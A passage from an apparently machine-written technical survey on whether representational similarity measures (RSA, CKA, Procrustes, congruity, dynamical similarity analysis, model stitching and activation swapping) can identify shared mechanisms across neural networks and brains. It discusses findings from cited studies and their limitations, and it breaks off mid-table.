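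This result is a reason to prefer measures with little or no fitting, such as RSA, CKA and Procrustes, for identifying a model. But a measure can also be too strict and penalise harmless differences, such as extra copies of a neuron. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes choosing how flexible a mapping should be by checking that it predicts the same brain area well across individuals while keeping different areas distinct. It applies this standard to a simulated population of noisy AlexNets that differ in seed, where the correct correspondence is known.

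### Where RSA recovers the right answer

RSA did well when *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt et al., 2023) tested whether it could identify which layer of AlexNet had produced simulated brain scans. Each simulated voxel, the smallest unit of a scan, averaged the activity of nearby units in the layer, and the simulation added the delay and noise of real functional MRI. A wrong layer scored significantly higher than the true one in only 1.5% of cases, at a 5% threshold with no correction for multiple comparisons.

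The main purpose of the work was to get the uncertainty right when both the participants and the images are samples. The usual method resamples both at once, which counts the measurement noise three times. Resampling only the images, or only the participants, counts it once. For large samples, Schütt and colleagues therefore estimate the variance of a model's score as

$$\hat\sigma^2=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{images}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{participants}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

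which leaves exactly one share of noise. With this correction, a wrong layer won significantly in 0.3% of simulations. The variance estimates were accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 images, and similar checks on resampled human brain scans and recordings from mice also supported the method.

These percentages count only significant wins by a wrong layer, so we can't tell from them how often the true layer ranked first. The candidates were also layers of the same network that produced the data. The test therefore shows that RSA can distinguish quite different geometries despite noisy measurements, but not that it can recognise an architecture trained from another seed.

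Recovering the right layer also depended on modelling the measurements correctly. When the analysis ignored the averaging within voxels, RSA systematically favoured the wrong layer. Giving the candidates a little flexibility, by allowing for several possible amounts of averaging, avoided this problem.

Another simulation shows why statistical tests need to account for the sampling of images. Schütt and colleagues created two models that were equally good over 1,000 stimuli, then compared them on a smaller sample. Tests that treated only the participants as a random sample found a false difference in up to 60% of simulations with 40 participants. Adding participants made the problem worse because it made the estimates more precise for those particular stimuli. Tests that also accounted for the sampling of stimuli kept false positives below 5%.

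### When the inputs make different systems look alike

Resampling the images can't correct a flaw they all share. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways the inputs can make RSA scores misleading. In the "mimic effect", different systems get a high score because the features they use vary together in the inputs. In the "modulation effect", the score for the same two systems changes with the inputs.

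Their simplest example has two systems, one that compares inputs by distance and another that compares them by angle. If the inputs form two clusters centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), the centres are 9.9 apart and the angle between them, measured from the origin, is 76 degrees. Both systems separate the clusters, and their geometries are highly correlated. If the centres are at (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are still 9.9 apart, but the angle is zero. Only the distance-based system separates these clusters, and the correlation is low.

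Dujmović and colleagues then produced both effects in trained networks. They trained image classifiers on either ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs or copies in which a single pixel marked the class. The networks trained on the marked copies learned to rely entirely on the pixel and performed near chance without it. They resemble the earlier example of a network that reads a mark in the corner, but here the researchers chose where the mark for each class went. When they placed marks close together for classes that the ordinary networks represented similarly, the RSA score between the two kinds of network was almost as high as between two ordinary networks. Mark positions unrelated to those similarities gave much lower scores, although those networks relied on the pixel just as much. Without the pixels, all the scores were low.

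The same method worked with brain recordings. A network that relied only on a small patch matched recordings from monkeys as well as a normally trained network did, provided that the patch positions followed the geometry of the recordings. For human brain scans, Dujmović and colleagues positioned the patches by hand, without fitting them to the data, using a simple hierarchy that separated animate things from inanimate ones and faces from bodies. The resulting network again scored as well as a normal one.

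This last experiment is the most worrying, because many ordinary features follow the same hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than aeroplanes in colour and texture as well as in shape. Dujmović and colleagues call mistaken conclusions about mechanism probable, which goes further than their evidence, because the marks were artificial and, as they acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether such confounds explain any published result. The experiments do show that a high RSA score on images from a few broad categories is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Correcting for chance wouldn't help, but comparing distances within each category would be a harder test, because a class mark contains no information about which dogs are most alike.

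### Choosing inputs that separate the candidates

In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) chose inputs to distinguish between models. Their six networks shared an architecture but were trained on different tasks, such as identifying people or reconstructing images. Treating each network in turn as the true one, they measured how much better a copy trained from a different seed predicted its similarity judgments than the best rival network did. They then adjusted pairs of artificial faces to increase this advantage. In simulations, they recovered the true network more often with the adjusted faces than with random ones, for all three kinds of face tested. The improvement may be slightly exaggerated because they kept the best 12 of 36 adjusted sets, chosen partly for recovery accuracy.

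The adjusted faces also helped distinguish the networks in a comparison with 864 people. On random front-facing synthetic faces, no network predicted people's judgments significantly better than another. On the adjusted versions, four networks did clearly better than the other two. But even a clear ranking may hold for only one kind of input. A network trained to identify people in photographs did worse than four of the other five on random synthetic faces seen from different angles, but better than all five on random photorealistic faces.

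The ranking of model pairs by similarity is more stable across broader collections of images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found an average correlation of 0.756 between the similarity scores that the same pairs received on two datasets. The scores themselves differed between datasets, so a CKA of 0.8 on one isn't equivalent to 0.8 on another.

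Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared the effect of changing the inputs with that of changing the measure. They used RSA to test how well 27 representations of speech reproduced the known acoustic arrangement of vowels. Across English vowels, pretrained models scored 0.0545 higher on average than simple features of the sound. When two analysts each drew five vowels at random, the advantages they found for pretrained models differed by 0.146 on average. Five vowels give only ten distances to correlate, so some of this difference is ordinary sampling noise, but a researcher who reports one set of vowels would never see it.

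Rankings were more stable with more vowels. Among the 16 representations left after excluding untrained ones and other controls, rankings from two random sets of 14 vowels correlated at 0.84, while rankings from RSA and Procrustes correlated at 0.64. With five vowels, the correlation between sets fell to 0.31. The paper's title is therefore too broad for rankings, where the choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of measure only when the set was small.

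The result of a comparison depends on the inputs used. Khaous and Wisniewski recommend reporting which categories a comparison used and how the researchers selected the examples, because no summary they tried could replace the full list. Before collecting data, researchers can also run a recovery test on the planned inputs, treating one candidate network as the source and checking whether the measure identifies it. If the inputs can't distinguish the candidates in this test, they are unlikely to do so when the source is a brain.

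## Can a measure tell apart networks that work in different known ways?

A recovery test is easy to score when the hidden fact is a network's architecture, because the researcher chose it. Mechanisms are harder to test, because two networks with the same architecture can work differently, and ordinary training doesn't show which algorithm a network has learned. The shortcuts planted in ReSi come close to a known mechanism, but they determine only which feature a network relies on, not how it gets from that feature to the answer.

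### Where known algorithms come from

The most direct way to get a network whose algorithm is known is to write the algorithm first and then turn it into a network. RASP is a programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some instructions apply the same function at every position, like a transformer's feedforward layers. Others select positions by a yes-or-no rule and average the values there, like attention. A compiler called Tracr translates RASP programs into transformer weights. But compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of their capacity.

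Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, use a compiled network as a template for training a more realistic one. They run the compiled network on one input but replace a component's output with the value it has on another input, which may change the answer. The new network has to give the same answer when they make the same swap in its matching component. Writing *H* for the compiled network and *N* for the new one, training minimises

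$$\sum_{b,s}\ell\big(H_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\,N_{V'\leftarrow s}(b)\big)+\sum_{b,s}\ell\big(y_b,\,N_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

along with the ordinary error on the task. Here *b* and *s* are the two inputs, *V* and *V*′ are matching components, *U* is a component of *N* that has no match, *y* is the correct answer, and ℓ measures error. The second sum penalises the network if swapping an unmatched component changes its answer. Without this penalty, a network can pass every test on its matched components while unmatched ones do part of the work, and Gupta and colleagues found that this happened in practice.

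The full collection has 86 networks. The main ones were trained until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. That result is guaranteed only for inputs like those in training, and unmatched components can still add a constant to the output.

A third method is to train a network normally and work out its algorithm afterwards. This gives the most natural networks, but the ground truth is an interpretation that other researchers may dispute.

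### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used the first two methods to test whether a network's representations reveal its algorithm. They wrote six algorithms by hand for one task, deciding whether a list of ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, contains every number exactly once.

Four of the algorithms start by sorting the list. One then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. This works because equal neighbours have the same parity, while ten different numbers between 1 and 10 must include every number in that range, so they alternate when sorted. Another sorts in descending order, adds each number's position to it, and checks that the results are all the same. The remaining two algorithms look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers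 in the list and checks whether any count appears twice.

Sun and Toneva compiled each algorithm and used the method of Gupta and colleagues to train 100 varied implementations of it, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy is almost no help in identifying which algorithm a network uses.

Their measure, congruity, asks whether networks with different algorithms are further apart than networks with the same one. The calculation has four steps:

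1. Draw two implementations of the first algorithm, *h*₁ and *h*₁\*, and two of the second, *h*₂ and *h*₂\*.
2. Measure how well linear maps can predict *h*₁'s activations from *h*₁\*'s and the reverse, then do the same for *h*₁ and *h*₂. Add a point if *h*₁ is at least as close to *h*₁\* as to *h*₂.
3. Add another point if *h*₂ is at least as close to *h*₂\* as to *h*₁.
4. Repeat this *n* times and convert the total number of points, *S*, into a score:

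$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{S}{n}-1\right|$$

If the algorithms are the same, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so *S*/*n* and congruity are both about 1. If every network is closer to networks with the same algorithm than to the others, *S*/*n* is 2 and congruity is 0.

A large distance between two networks isn't evidence that they use different algorithms if implementations of a single algorithm are just as far apart. This method makes that comparison possible, unlike a single score for one pair of networks. It therefore allows for cases like the two-layer linear networks, where one function was compatible with many representations.

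Congruity was high when both sets of networks used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The 0.43 appears to average all 16 scores among the four sorting algorithms, including the four that compare an algorithm with itself. If those four are close to 1, the scores between different sorting algorithms average only about 0.24. The measure still separated sorting from counting almost perfectly, and it showed some similarity between different algorithms that share a sorting step.

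The conditions favoured this kind of measure. Constrained training makes a network hold the program's intermediate results in particular components, where a linear map can recover them. Each network also needs at least as many layers as its compiled program, so algorithms with longer programs may produce deeper networks, and depth alone could help separate them. Scoring the same 600 networks pair by pair with CKA or Procrustes would show how much comparing sets adds.

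The formula can also give perfect congruity when two sets of networks are easy to tell apart. This happens when the implementations of one algorithm are spread widely around a tight cluster of implementations of another. Networks in the cluster are always closest to their own kind, which adds one point per round, while the spread-out networks add none because they are always closer to the cluster than to one another. *S*/*n* is therefore 1, which counts as perfect congruity. Reporting the two kinds of point separately would reveal the problem.

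Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect representations with algorithms. They define the distance between two algorithms by how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. In outline, their upper bound is

$$d(A_1,A_2)\;\le\;\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+\text{error terms}$$

where *d*ᵣₑₚᵣ is the distance between the two networks' representations and each κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same algorithm. If an algorithm has very different implementations, κ is large and a close match between two networks guarantees little.

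One error term measures how far each layer is from a linear function of the network's output. A sorted list is not a linear function of a yes-or-no answer, so this term can't be small for the layers that distinguish the sorting algorithms. The experiment is therefore better evidence for congruity than the bounds are.

### Two families of language models

Sun and Toneva then used language models and the sentence-completion task described earlier, in which the model must name the person receiving something. In earlier circuit analyses, Merullo et al. and Tigges et al. had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one.

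Sun and Toneva didn't have 100 implementations of GPT-2's circuit, so they made variants of each model. They identified the attention heads that the task doesn't depend on and replaced their outputs with those from a sentence with the two names swapped. The altered model should still work the same way. With ten variants of each model and 200 sentences, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. There were exceptions, such as the relatively high congruity between Pythia-160M and GPT-2-medium.

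The result is consistent with the known circuits, but almost any measure that can distinguish model families would produce it, because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and vocabulary as well as in their circuits. A better test would use a task that both families solve with the same circuit, or two models from one family that solve a task differently.

Congruity also requires some knowledge of the mechanism before the comparison starts. Sun and Toneva point out that a researcher needs only a list of components that don't matter, not the smallest possible circuit. But ablating heads one at a time can make duplicates look unimportant, so the researcher also needs to check that making all of a variant's replacements together leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

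### Reorganising the units

Congruity suggests that representations can reveal an algorithm, but the digit-recognition experiment by Bertram and colleagues, described earlier, raises the question of whether the standard scores can miss one. Their network passes each image through two convolutional layers to 800 units, which feed directly into ten outputs. Each unit has a preferred digit and a response profile, which is its activity across a batch of images. The extra training term pulls together the profiles of units that prefer the same digit and pushes the others apart, so the units specialize in particular digits.

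To measure this change, Bertram and colleagues treated each unit as a point, placed according to its responses, and compared the two clouds of units by Gromov–Wasserstein distance:

$$\mathrm{GW}=\sqrt{\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\left|C_{ii'}-D_{jj'}\right|^2\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}}$$

*C* holds the distances between units in one network, *D* holds those in the other, and π is a soft matching of units across the networks. The distance is small if some matching makes the two sets of distances agree. They converted it to a similarity with a maximum of 1 and trained 20 networks of each kind:

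| Measure | Among ordinary networks | Between clustered and ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (similarity version) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

By the first three measures, a clustered network is about as close to an ordinary one as a network trained from another seed would be. These measures do respond somewhat to the change, however. When the extra term was five times stronger, RSA with the original network fell to 0.90 and CKA to 0.94, while Gromov–Wasserstein similarity fell to 0.28 and accuracy stayed above 98%.

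Whether the clustered networks have a different mechanism is less clear. Because the Procrustes scores are high and the next layer is linear, a rotated set of output weights could produce nearly the same answers from either population. In that sense, the two networks compute similar quantities but distribute them differently over their units. But producing specialized units requires different weights in the earlier layers, so the mechanisms do differ if a mechanism is defined by what each unit does.

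The differences in attribution and robustness mentioned earlier are fairly weak evidence. Attribution was concentrated on somewhat fewer units in the clustered networks. Its entropy fell from 5.92 to 5.76, which is like going from 372 equally important units to 316 if the entropy was measured with natural logarithms. Average accuracy on heavily blurred digits fell from 31.8% to 28.2%, but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur.

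Bertram and colleagues don't claim to have identified causal circuits, and they acknowledge that the extra training term changed the units' selectivity and connections at the same time. The fall in Gromov–Wasserstein similarity is also almost guaranteed, because the term clusters the units and the measure responds to clustering. The experiment would need two networks whose steps are known to differ, as in the permutation task, to show that the standard measures miss a change of algorithm and not only a change in how units are organised.

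### Comparing rules of change

Recurrent networks offer another kind of evidence about mechanism, because their activity changes over time. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares the rules behind those changes. For each network, it fits a matrix *A* that predicts the next state from the current one, where each state also includes delayed copies of earlier activity. It then finds the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two matrices:

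$$d_{\mathrm{DSA}}=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert A_1-QA_2Q^{\top}\rVert_F$$

Suppose two networks each store two quantities, and at every step the first halves and the second falls by a tenth. If the first quantity starts large in one network and the second starts large in the other, their activity follows paths of different shapes, and CKA and Procrustes detect a difference. The quantities change by the same rule in both networks, so an ideal DSA distance is zero.

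In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (2024), Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues tested the measures on networks that should share some components. In one task of the kind they used, a network receives two signals, waits, and then chooses the weaker one. This combines a memory task with a rule that reverses the choice. Driscoll and colleagues had earlier found that recurrent networks solve such compound tasks by combining patterns of activity from the simpler tasks.

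The reference networks learned the compound task directly. Others first learned all or only some of its subtasks. After partial pretraining, the researchers froze every weight except those on the inputs, so the networks had to reuse their existing dynamics. The researchers expected fully pretrained networks to be closest to the reference networks, followed by partly pretrained ones and then untrained ones. With 72 networks in each group, only DSA produced this order.

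This is weaker ground truth than a compiled algorithm, because Guilhot and colleagues inferred the shared components from the training history and didn't verify them in each network. DSA also failed to distinguish between different amounts of partial overlap. Larger DSA distances did go with larger differences in accuracy throughout training, unlike CKA and Procrustes distances. But DSA explained only 12% of the variation (*R*² = 0.12), and the 3,456 comparisons reused the same networks many times.

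They don't know why the other two measures did worse. In a simpler test with artificial signals, noise affected DSA slightly less, but they describe the differences as very minor. However, when Bertram and colleagues selected neurons either from across the whole range of response types or from a few tight groups, DSA did not reliably distinguish the two selections.

Guilhot and colleagues also applied DSA to Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture. Most groups of networks, including untrained ones, were about equally close to the reference networks. They suggest that Mamba may learn these simple tasks without changing its internal dynamics much, but DSA may instead miss the changes. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone, because nobody has worked out the algorithms in these networks.

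### Clocks and pizzas

The best-known case of two algorithms in ordinary trained networks is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers *a* and *b* on a clock with 59 positions. Many of the networks place each number on a circle, with *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/59. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, determines how many times the numbers wind around the circle.

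The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to tell which line the midpoint is on. This is harder when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre. The scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer *c* differ by one factor:

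$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to distinguish the algorithms. They also checked whether small changes to the representations of *a* and *b* affect the output in the same way, as the pizza algorithm implies. In a network with constant attention, the two responses had a similarity of 99%, and the score of the correct answer depended strongly on *a* − *b*. In a standard transformer, the similarity was 33% and the dependence was much weaker. Across networks with intermediate amounts of attention, the results shifted from one pattern to the other, and some of these networks may combine both algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers had circular representations.

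We can calculate what linear CKA would be if two networks followed these formulas exactly, with one frequency each and every pair of numbers as input:

| Stage | Clock and pizza, same frequency | Two clocks, different frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| The two numbers on their circles | 1 | 0 |
| After combining the numbers | 0 | 0 |
| Scores for the possible answers | 0.81 | 0 |

The CKA between the two algorithms could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the layer. It is 0 after the combining step because the clock's summed angle is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the separate coordinates. The 0.81 is 8/π², and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that one algorithm's formula explains the same fraction of the variance in the other's outputs.

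The last column shows a more serious problem for CKA. Two networks can use exactly the same algorithm and answer every sum correctly, yet have a CKA of 0 at every stage, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. Real networks use several of the 29 possible frequencies, but two networks with three random frequencies each would still have none in common about 71% of the time.

### Are they really different algorithms?

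In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed the claim that trained networks use two distinct algorithms. They took Zhong and colleagues' published example clock and pizza networks and grouped neurons by frequency in the first layer after attention. In the groups they examined, two directions explained over 99% of the variance in both networks, and the inputs filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the circle a true clock would produce. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. They concluded that both architectures implement the same algorithm and that the clock does not occur naturally.

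Inferring a shared algorithm from matching geometry is usually risky, but the inference has more support here because the paper gives a formula for each neuron's input, a sum of one wave in *a* and one in *b*. The formula describes what the layer computes as well as how its outputs are arranged. The two kinds of network still aren't identical. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated Zhong and colleagues' two tests, the results overlapped substantially but differed, most clearly in how symmetrically the outputs responded to *a* and *b*. They also found that a few neurons in the standard transformers respond partly to the summed angle, which suggests that attention does a little of the multiplication.

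The claim that the clock never occurs naturally may also be too broad. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the score of the correct answer hardly depended on *a* − *b* in any of the trained networks, which is what the clock formula predicts. But this is evidence only about their outputs, and a network could produce clock-like outputs without a clock-like first layer.

Part of the disagreement is about how much detail belongs in an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats clocks and pizzas as two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract procedure. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of plausible candidates, and the network combines several frequencies to single out the correct one. The paper compares this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections,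 which is the same method whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a linked list or a queue.

To compare neurons with different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues first relabel the numbers so that every neuron has a frequency of 1. No standard similarity measure does this, because they all match each input with itself. Congruity would probably fail here too if a researcher made the variants by altering unimportant components, as Sun and Toneva did for GPT-2. The variants would keep their original frequencies, so each network would be closer to its own variants than to another network using the same algorithm, and congruity would be 0. Training new implementations from different seeds would avoid this, because the frequencies would vary within each set as well as between sets.

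## Does exchanging activations between networks give a better test of shared mechanism?

Most of the measures so far compare recorded activity without measuring how later layers use it. Stitching is a more direct test, in which researchers feed one network's activations into another's later layers. If the second network still works, the two should be interchangeable at that point, even if their geometries differ.

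### How stitching works

To stitch network A into network B, a researcher keeps A's layers up to a chosen point and B's layers after it, and freezes the weights of both. A's neurons don't correspond to B's, so the researcher puts a small connecting layer between them and trains only that. If *R*ₐ stands for A's early layers, *S* for the connecting layer and *T*ᵦ for B's later layers, the combined network computes

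$$F(x)=T_B\big(S(R_A(x))\big)$$

The usual score is the accuracy of this combined network divided by B's own accuracy. The connecting layer *S* is normally a linear map plus a constant, because a more powerful layer could solve the task by itself.

There are two common ways to train *S*. Direct matching makes the output of *S* as close as possible to B's own activations on the same inputs. Task training adjusts *S* to improve the combined network's answers.

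Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tried both task training and direct matching on convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. Task training almost always worked. On ResNet-20, it came close to B's accuracy at most layers and reached 80% of it at the worst layer. Direct matching did well at many layers but failed badly at others.

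They then compared this performance with similarity scores. During task training, CKA between the connecting layer's output and B's own activations fell while the combined network improved. In a second experiment, they stitched a trained network to itself, starting with a connecting layer that left activations unchanged, and trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the network's answers correct. CKA dropped below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92.

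CKA can also be high when a stitched network fails, and we can see this without an experiment. If we rotate B's activations at random, their CKA with the originals stays at 1, but B's later layers can no longer use the rotated activations. CKA is therefore a poor guide to whether a stitched network will work, though this doesn't show that stitching is a good guide to mechanism.

### Stitching random noise into a trained network

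Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built networks that they knew relied on different information. They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, so that either the shape or the colour was enough to identify it. One network learned to classify by shape alone and another by colour alone. At every layer they tried, stitching the colour network into the shape network produced a more accurate network than the shape network by itself.

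The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain coloured squares and stitched it into one trained only on grey digits, using the squares to train and test the connecting layer. The combined network was 100% accurate. They then replaced the first network with invented activations, which they made by drawing a random vector for each class and adding noise to produce many examples. They stitched these into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. From the third block onwards, accuracy was at least 96.6%, compared with 76.1% for the ResNet on real photographs.

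Some algebra shows why this is possible. Let *m*₁, …, *m*_C be the first network's average activations for the *C* classes, and let *t*_c be some activation that the second network classifies as *c*. In the simplest case, where the averages are linearly independent, there is always a matrix that sends each average to its target:

$$S\,m_c=t_c\ \text{ for every } c,\qquad S=TM^{+}$$

*M* and *T* hold the averages and the targets as columns, and *M*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *M*. Ten random vectors in a layer with hundreds of neurons are almost certainly linearly independent. If each class forms a tight cluster, all its members land close enough to the target for the second network to classify them correctly, regardless of where the clusters came from. When Smith and colleagues added more noise to the clusters, the combined network's accuracy fell, as this explanation predicts.

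The connecting layer learns which cluster to match with which target from the training labels, and these can set any pairing. Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself so that it classified every digit as the next one up. This also worked, especially in the later layers.

They also stitched a network trained on photographs into one trained to recognise birdsong, and the combined network classified ten kinds of photograph with 88.4% accuracy. But it beat the birdsong network's own accuracy of 78.0% only when they made the connection just before the final classifier. A linear map followed by a linear classifier is another linear classifier, so this result amounts to a probe on the photograph network. The noise experiment is more convincing because several blocks of the ResNet came after the connection.

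Smith and colleagues acknowledge that researchers using stitching don't normally train the connecting layer on a new task, which could be another objection. It doesn't apply to the first colour experiment, where both networks could already classify the images used for stitching. The earlier pair of networks, one that recognises animals and one that reads a mark in the corner, would probably also count as compatible under stitching on correctly marked photographs.

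A standard control, stitching with an untrained network, would not have caught the problem, because a network that has learned the wrong cue still sorts its inputs into classes, which an untrained network doesn't do. *Model Stitching* repeated its tests with untrained networks and found low accuracy almost everywhere, which shows that the connecting layers couldn't solve the task alone. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) likewise suggests stitching from a random network to measure how much the connecting layer learns by itself.

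### Restricting the connecting layer

One reply is to fit the connecting layer by matching activations directly instead of training it on the task. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether stitching rates a layer as most similar to itself when both halves come from the same network. With task training, it did so for only 64% of blocks in ResNet-18 and 24% in the small image transformer ViT-Ti. With direct matching, it did so in every case.

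They traced the failures to unnatural activations. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish activations produced by ordinary images from foreign ones. When they used task training to connect ResNet-18's last block to its first, the combined network kept its full accuracy, but the detector perfectly separated the connecting layer's output from natural activations. The later layers were producing correct outputs from inputs they would never normally receive. When direct matching produced accurate networks, the activations looked natural.

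Balogh and Jelasity also evaluated direct matching with versions of the sensitivity and specificity tests by Ding and colleagues. Across 12 combinations of test, architecture and dataset, its rank correlations with differences in probe accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 0.98, compared with 0.63 to 0.99 for linear CKA. This makes direct matching a strong competitor to the usual measures, though probe accuracy only measures what can be decoded.

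Direct matching gives most weight to directions of large variance, a familiar weakness, and a small error may grow as it passes through the later layers. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, found this growth with DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two 24-layer vision models trained on different data with different objectives. Direct matching left a tiny error at the connection but a much larger one in the final features, especially when the connection was early. Training the connecting layer to reproduce the second model's final features removed much of the later error, while the error at the connection stayed small.

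Functional latent alignment, a method from 2025, extends this idea. As Mai and colleagues describe it, it encourages a match both at the connection and in later layers. The connecting layer then has to take the second network through its usual intermediate states, which is harder than producing the right answer by any route.

This still isn't enough to detect that two networks rely on different cues. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* compared a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with one trained on copies containing a coloured pixel that gave away the class. Ordinary stitching gave their deep layers high similarity scores whether the connecting layer was trained by direct matching, functional latent alignment or task training. This is probably because deep layers retain little besides the class, so a network that gets the class from a pixel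 can reproduce most of their activity.

The paper's remedy is to test what the networks ignore as well as what they use. It constructs altered images that a network represents almost identically to the originals, and requires the match to hold for them too. A network that reads a pixel and one that recognises objects are insensitive to different changes. With this requirement, the similarity between them soon fell to chance for most ways of training the connecting layer, including functional latent alignment. The improvement comes from better inputs, which also helped in the recovery tests.

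Another difficulty with using stitching to measure similarity is that a very high score can come from a difference between two networks. Mai and colleagues trained combined networks in two stages, first on the final features and then on the task, and these networks often beat both original models. The extra trainable layer explains only part of this, because the combined networks also beat controls with the same layer inserted into each model alone. They conclude that stitching can merge complementary strengths, which is useful for building better systems.

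### Swapping part of an activation

Stitching replaces the second network's whole activation, so for each answer the connecting layer needs to supply only one activation that produces it. A stricter test replaces one part of the activation and leaves the rest unchanged. Because this swap inserts a specific value, rather than removing information as ablation does, the researcher can predict a specific change in behaviour.

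*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) applies this idea to pairs of networks. In the main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 items followed by a signal, and must then produce the same number of responses. Suppose network 1 has read three items and network 2 has read seven. If both store the count in a form the other can use, moving the count from network 2 to network 1 should make network 1 produce seven responses.

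The count may be spread across many neurons, so the method learns a rotation for each network, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ (with a change of scale allowed), that gathers the relevant information into the first few coordinates. A swap then produces the activation

$$h_1^{\text{new}}=Q_1^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_1h_1+D\,Q_2h_2\big]$$

where *D* keeps those first few coordinates and sets the rest to zero, assuming that the two layers have equal width. The rotations are trained on swaps in both directions between the networks and on swaps within each network. The within-network swaps encourage the method to leave irrelevant activity out of the shared coordinates. The score is the share of new swaps that have the predicted effect, taken from whichever direction does worst.

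Between recurrent networks trained on the counting task, one-way stitching worked almost perfectly even when the connecting layer could transmit only two dimensions, while Model Alignment Search, which requires the exchange to work in both directions, needed about four. Grant argues that stitching can use activity that has no effect in the first network and can ignore natural variation in the second.

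The most informative comparison was between a recurrent network and a small transformer. They had fairly similar hidden states by CKA and RSA, but swaps between them mostly failed. Earlier work had found that these transformers recalculate the count from the preceding items at every step, whereas a recurrent network carries it forward. Changing the transformer's state at one step therefore can't change the count it uses later. Here, swapping detected a known difference in mechanism that the geometric scores did not. However, the evidence comes from only two seeds of each kind of network on a simple task.

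The method can also isolate one quantity, such as a count. Grant trained other recurrent networks to give the count modulo 4, or rounded to a multiple of 3. Swapping the count worked within each network, but less well between networks trained on different tasks. The networks all represented number, but apparently in different forms.

### Transferring a change

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether a proposed map between two language models carries over the effects of a change. It uses four pairings of layers from Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. For each pairing, it fits a linear map *W* on half of the texts to predict the second model's activations from the first's.

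The intervention test takes the difference δ between the first model's activations on two texts and adds it to that model's activations at one position in a third text. It adds *W*δ at the same position in the second model, then correlates the resulting changes in the two models' predictions. If the map *W* matches parts that play the same role, the predictions should change in similar ways. *W* passes if the median correlation is above 0.2.

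The study compared this test with a descriptive criterion, which accepts a map if it explains more than half of the variance on new text or if linear CKA is above 0.5. It applied both to the genuine map and to five deliberately bad alternatives, called nulls. The *R*², CKA and effect correlations below are medians over the four pairings:

| Proposed map | *R*² on new text | CKA | Accepted by *R*² or CKA | Correlation of effects |
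|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Fitted to shuffled pairs of activations | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Genuine map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | −0.01 |
| Fitted to random numbers with the right covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 |
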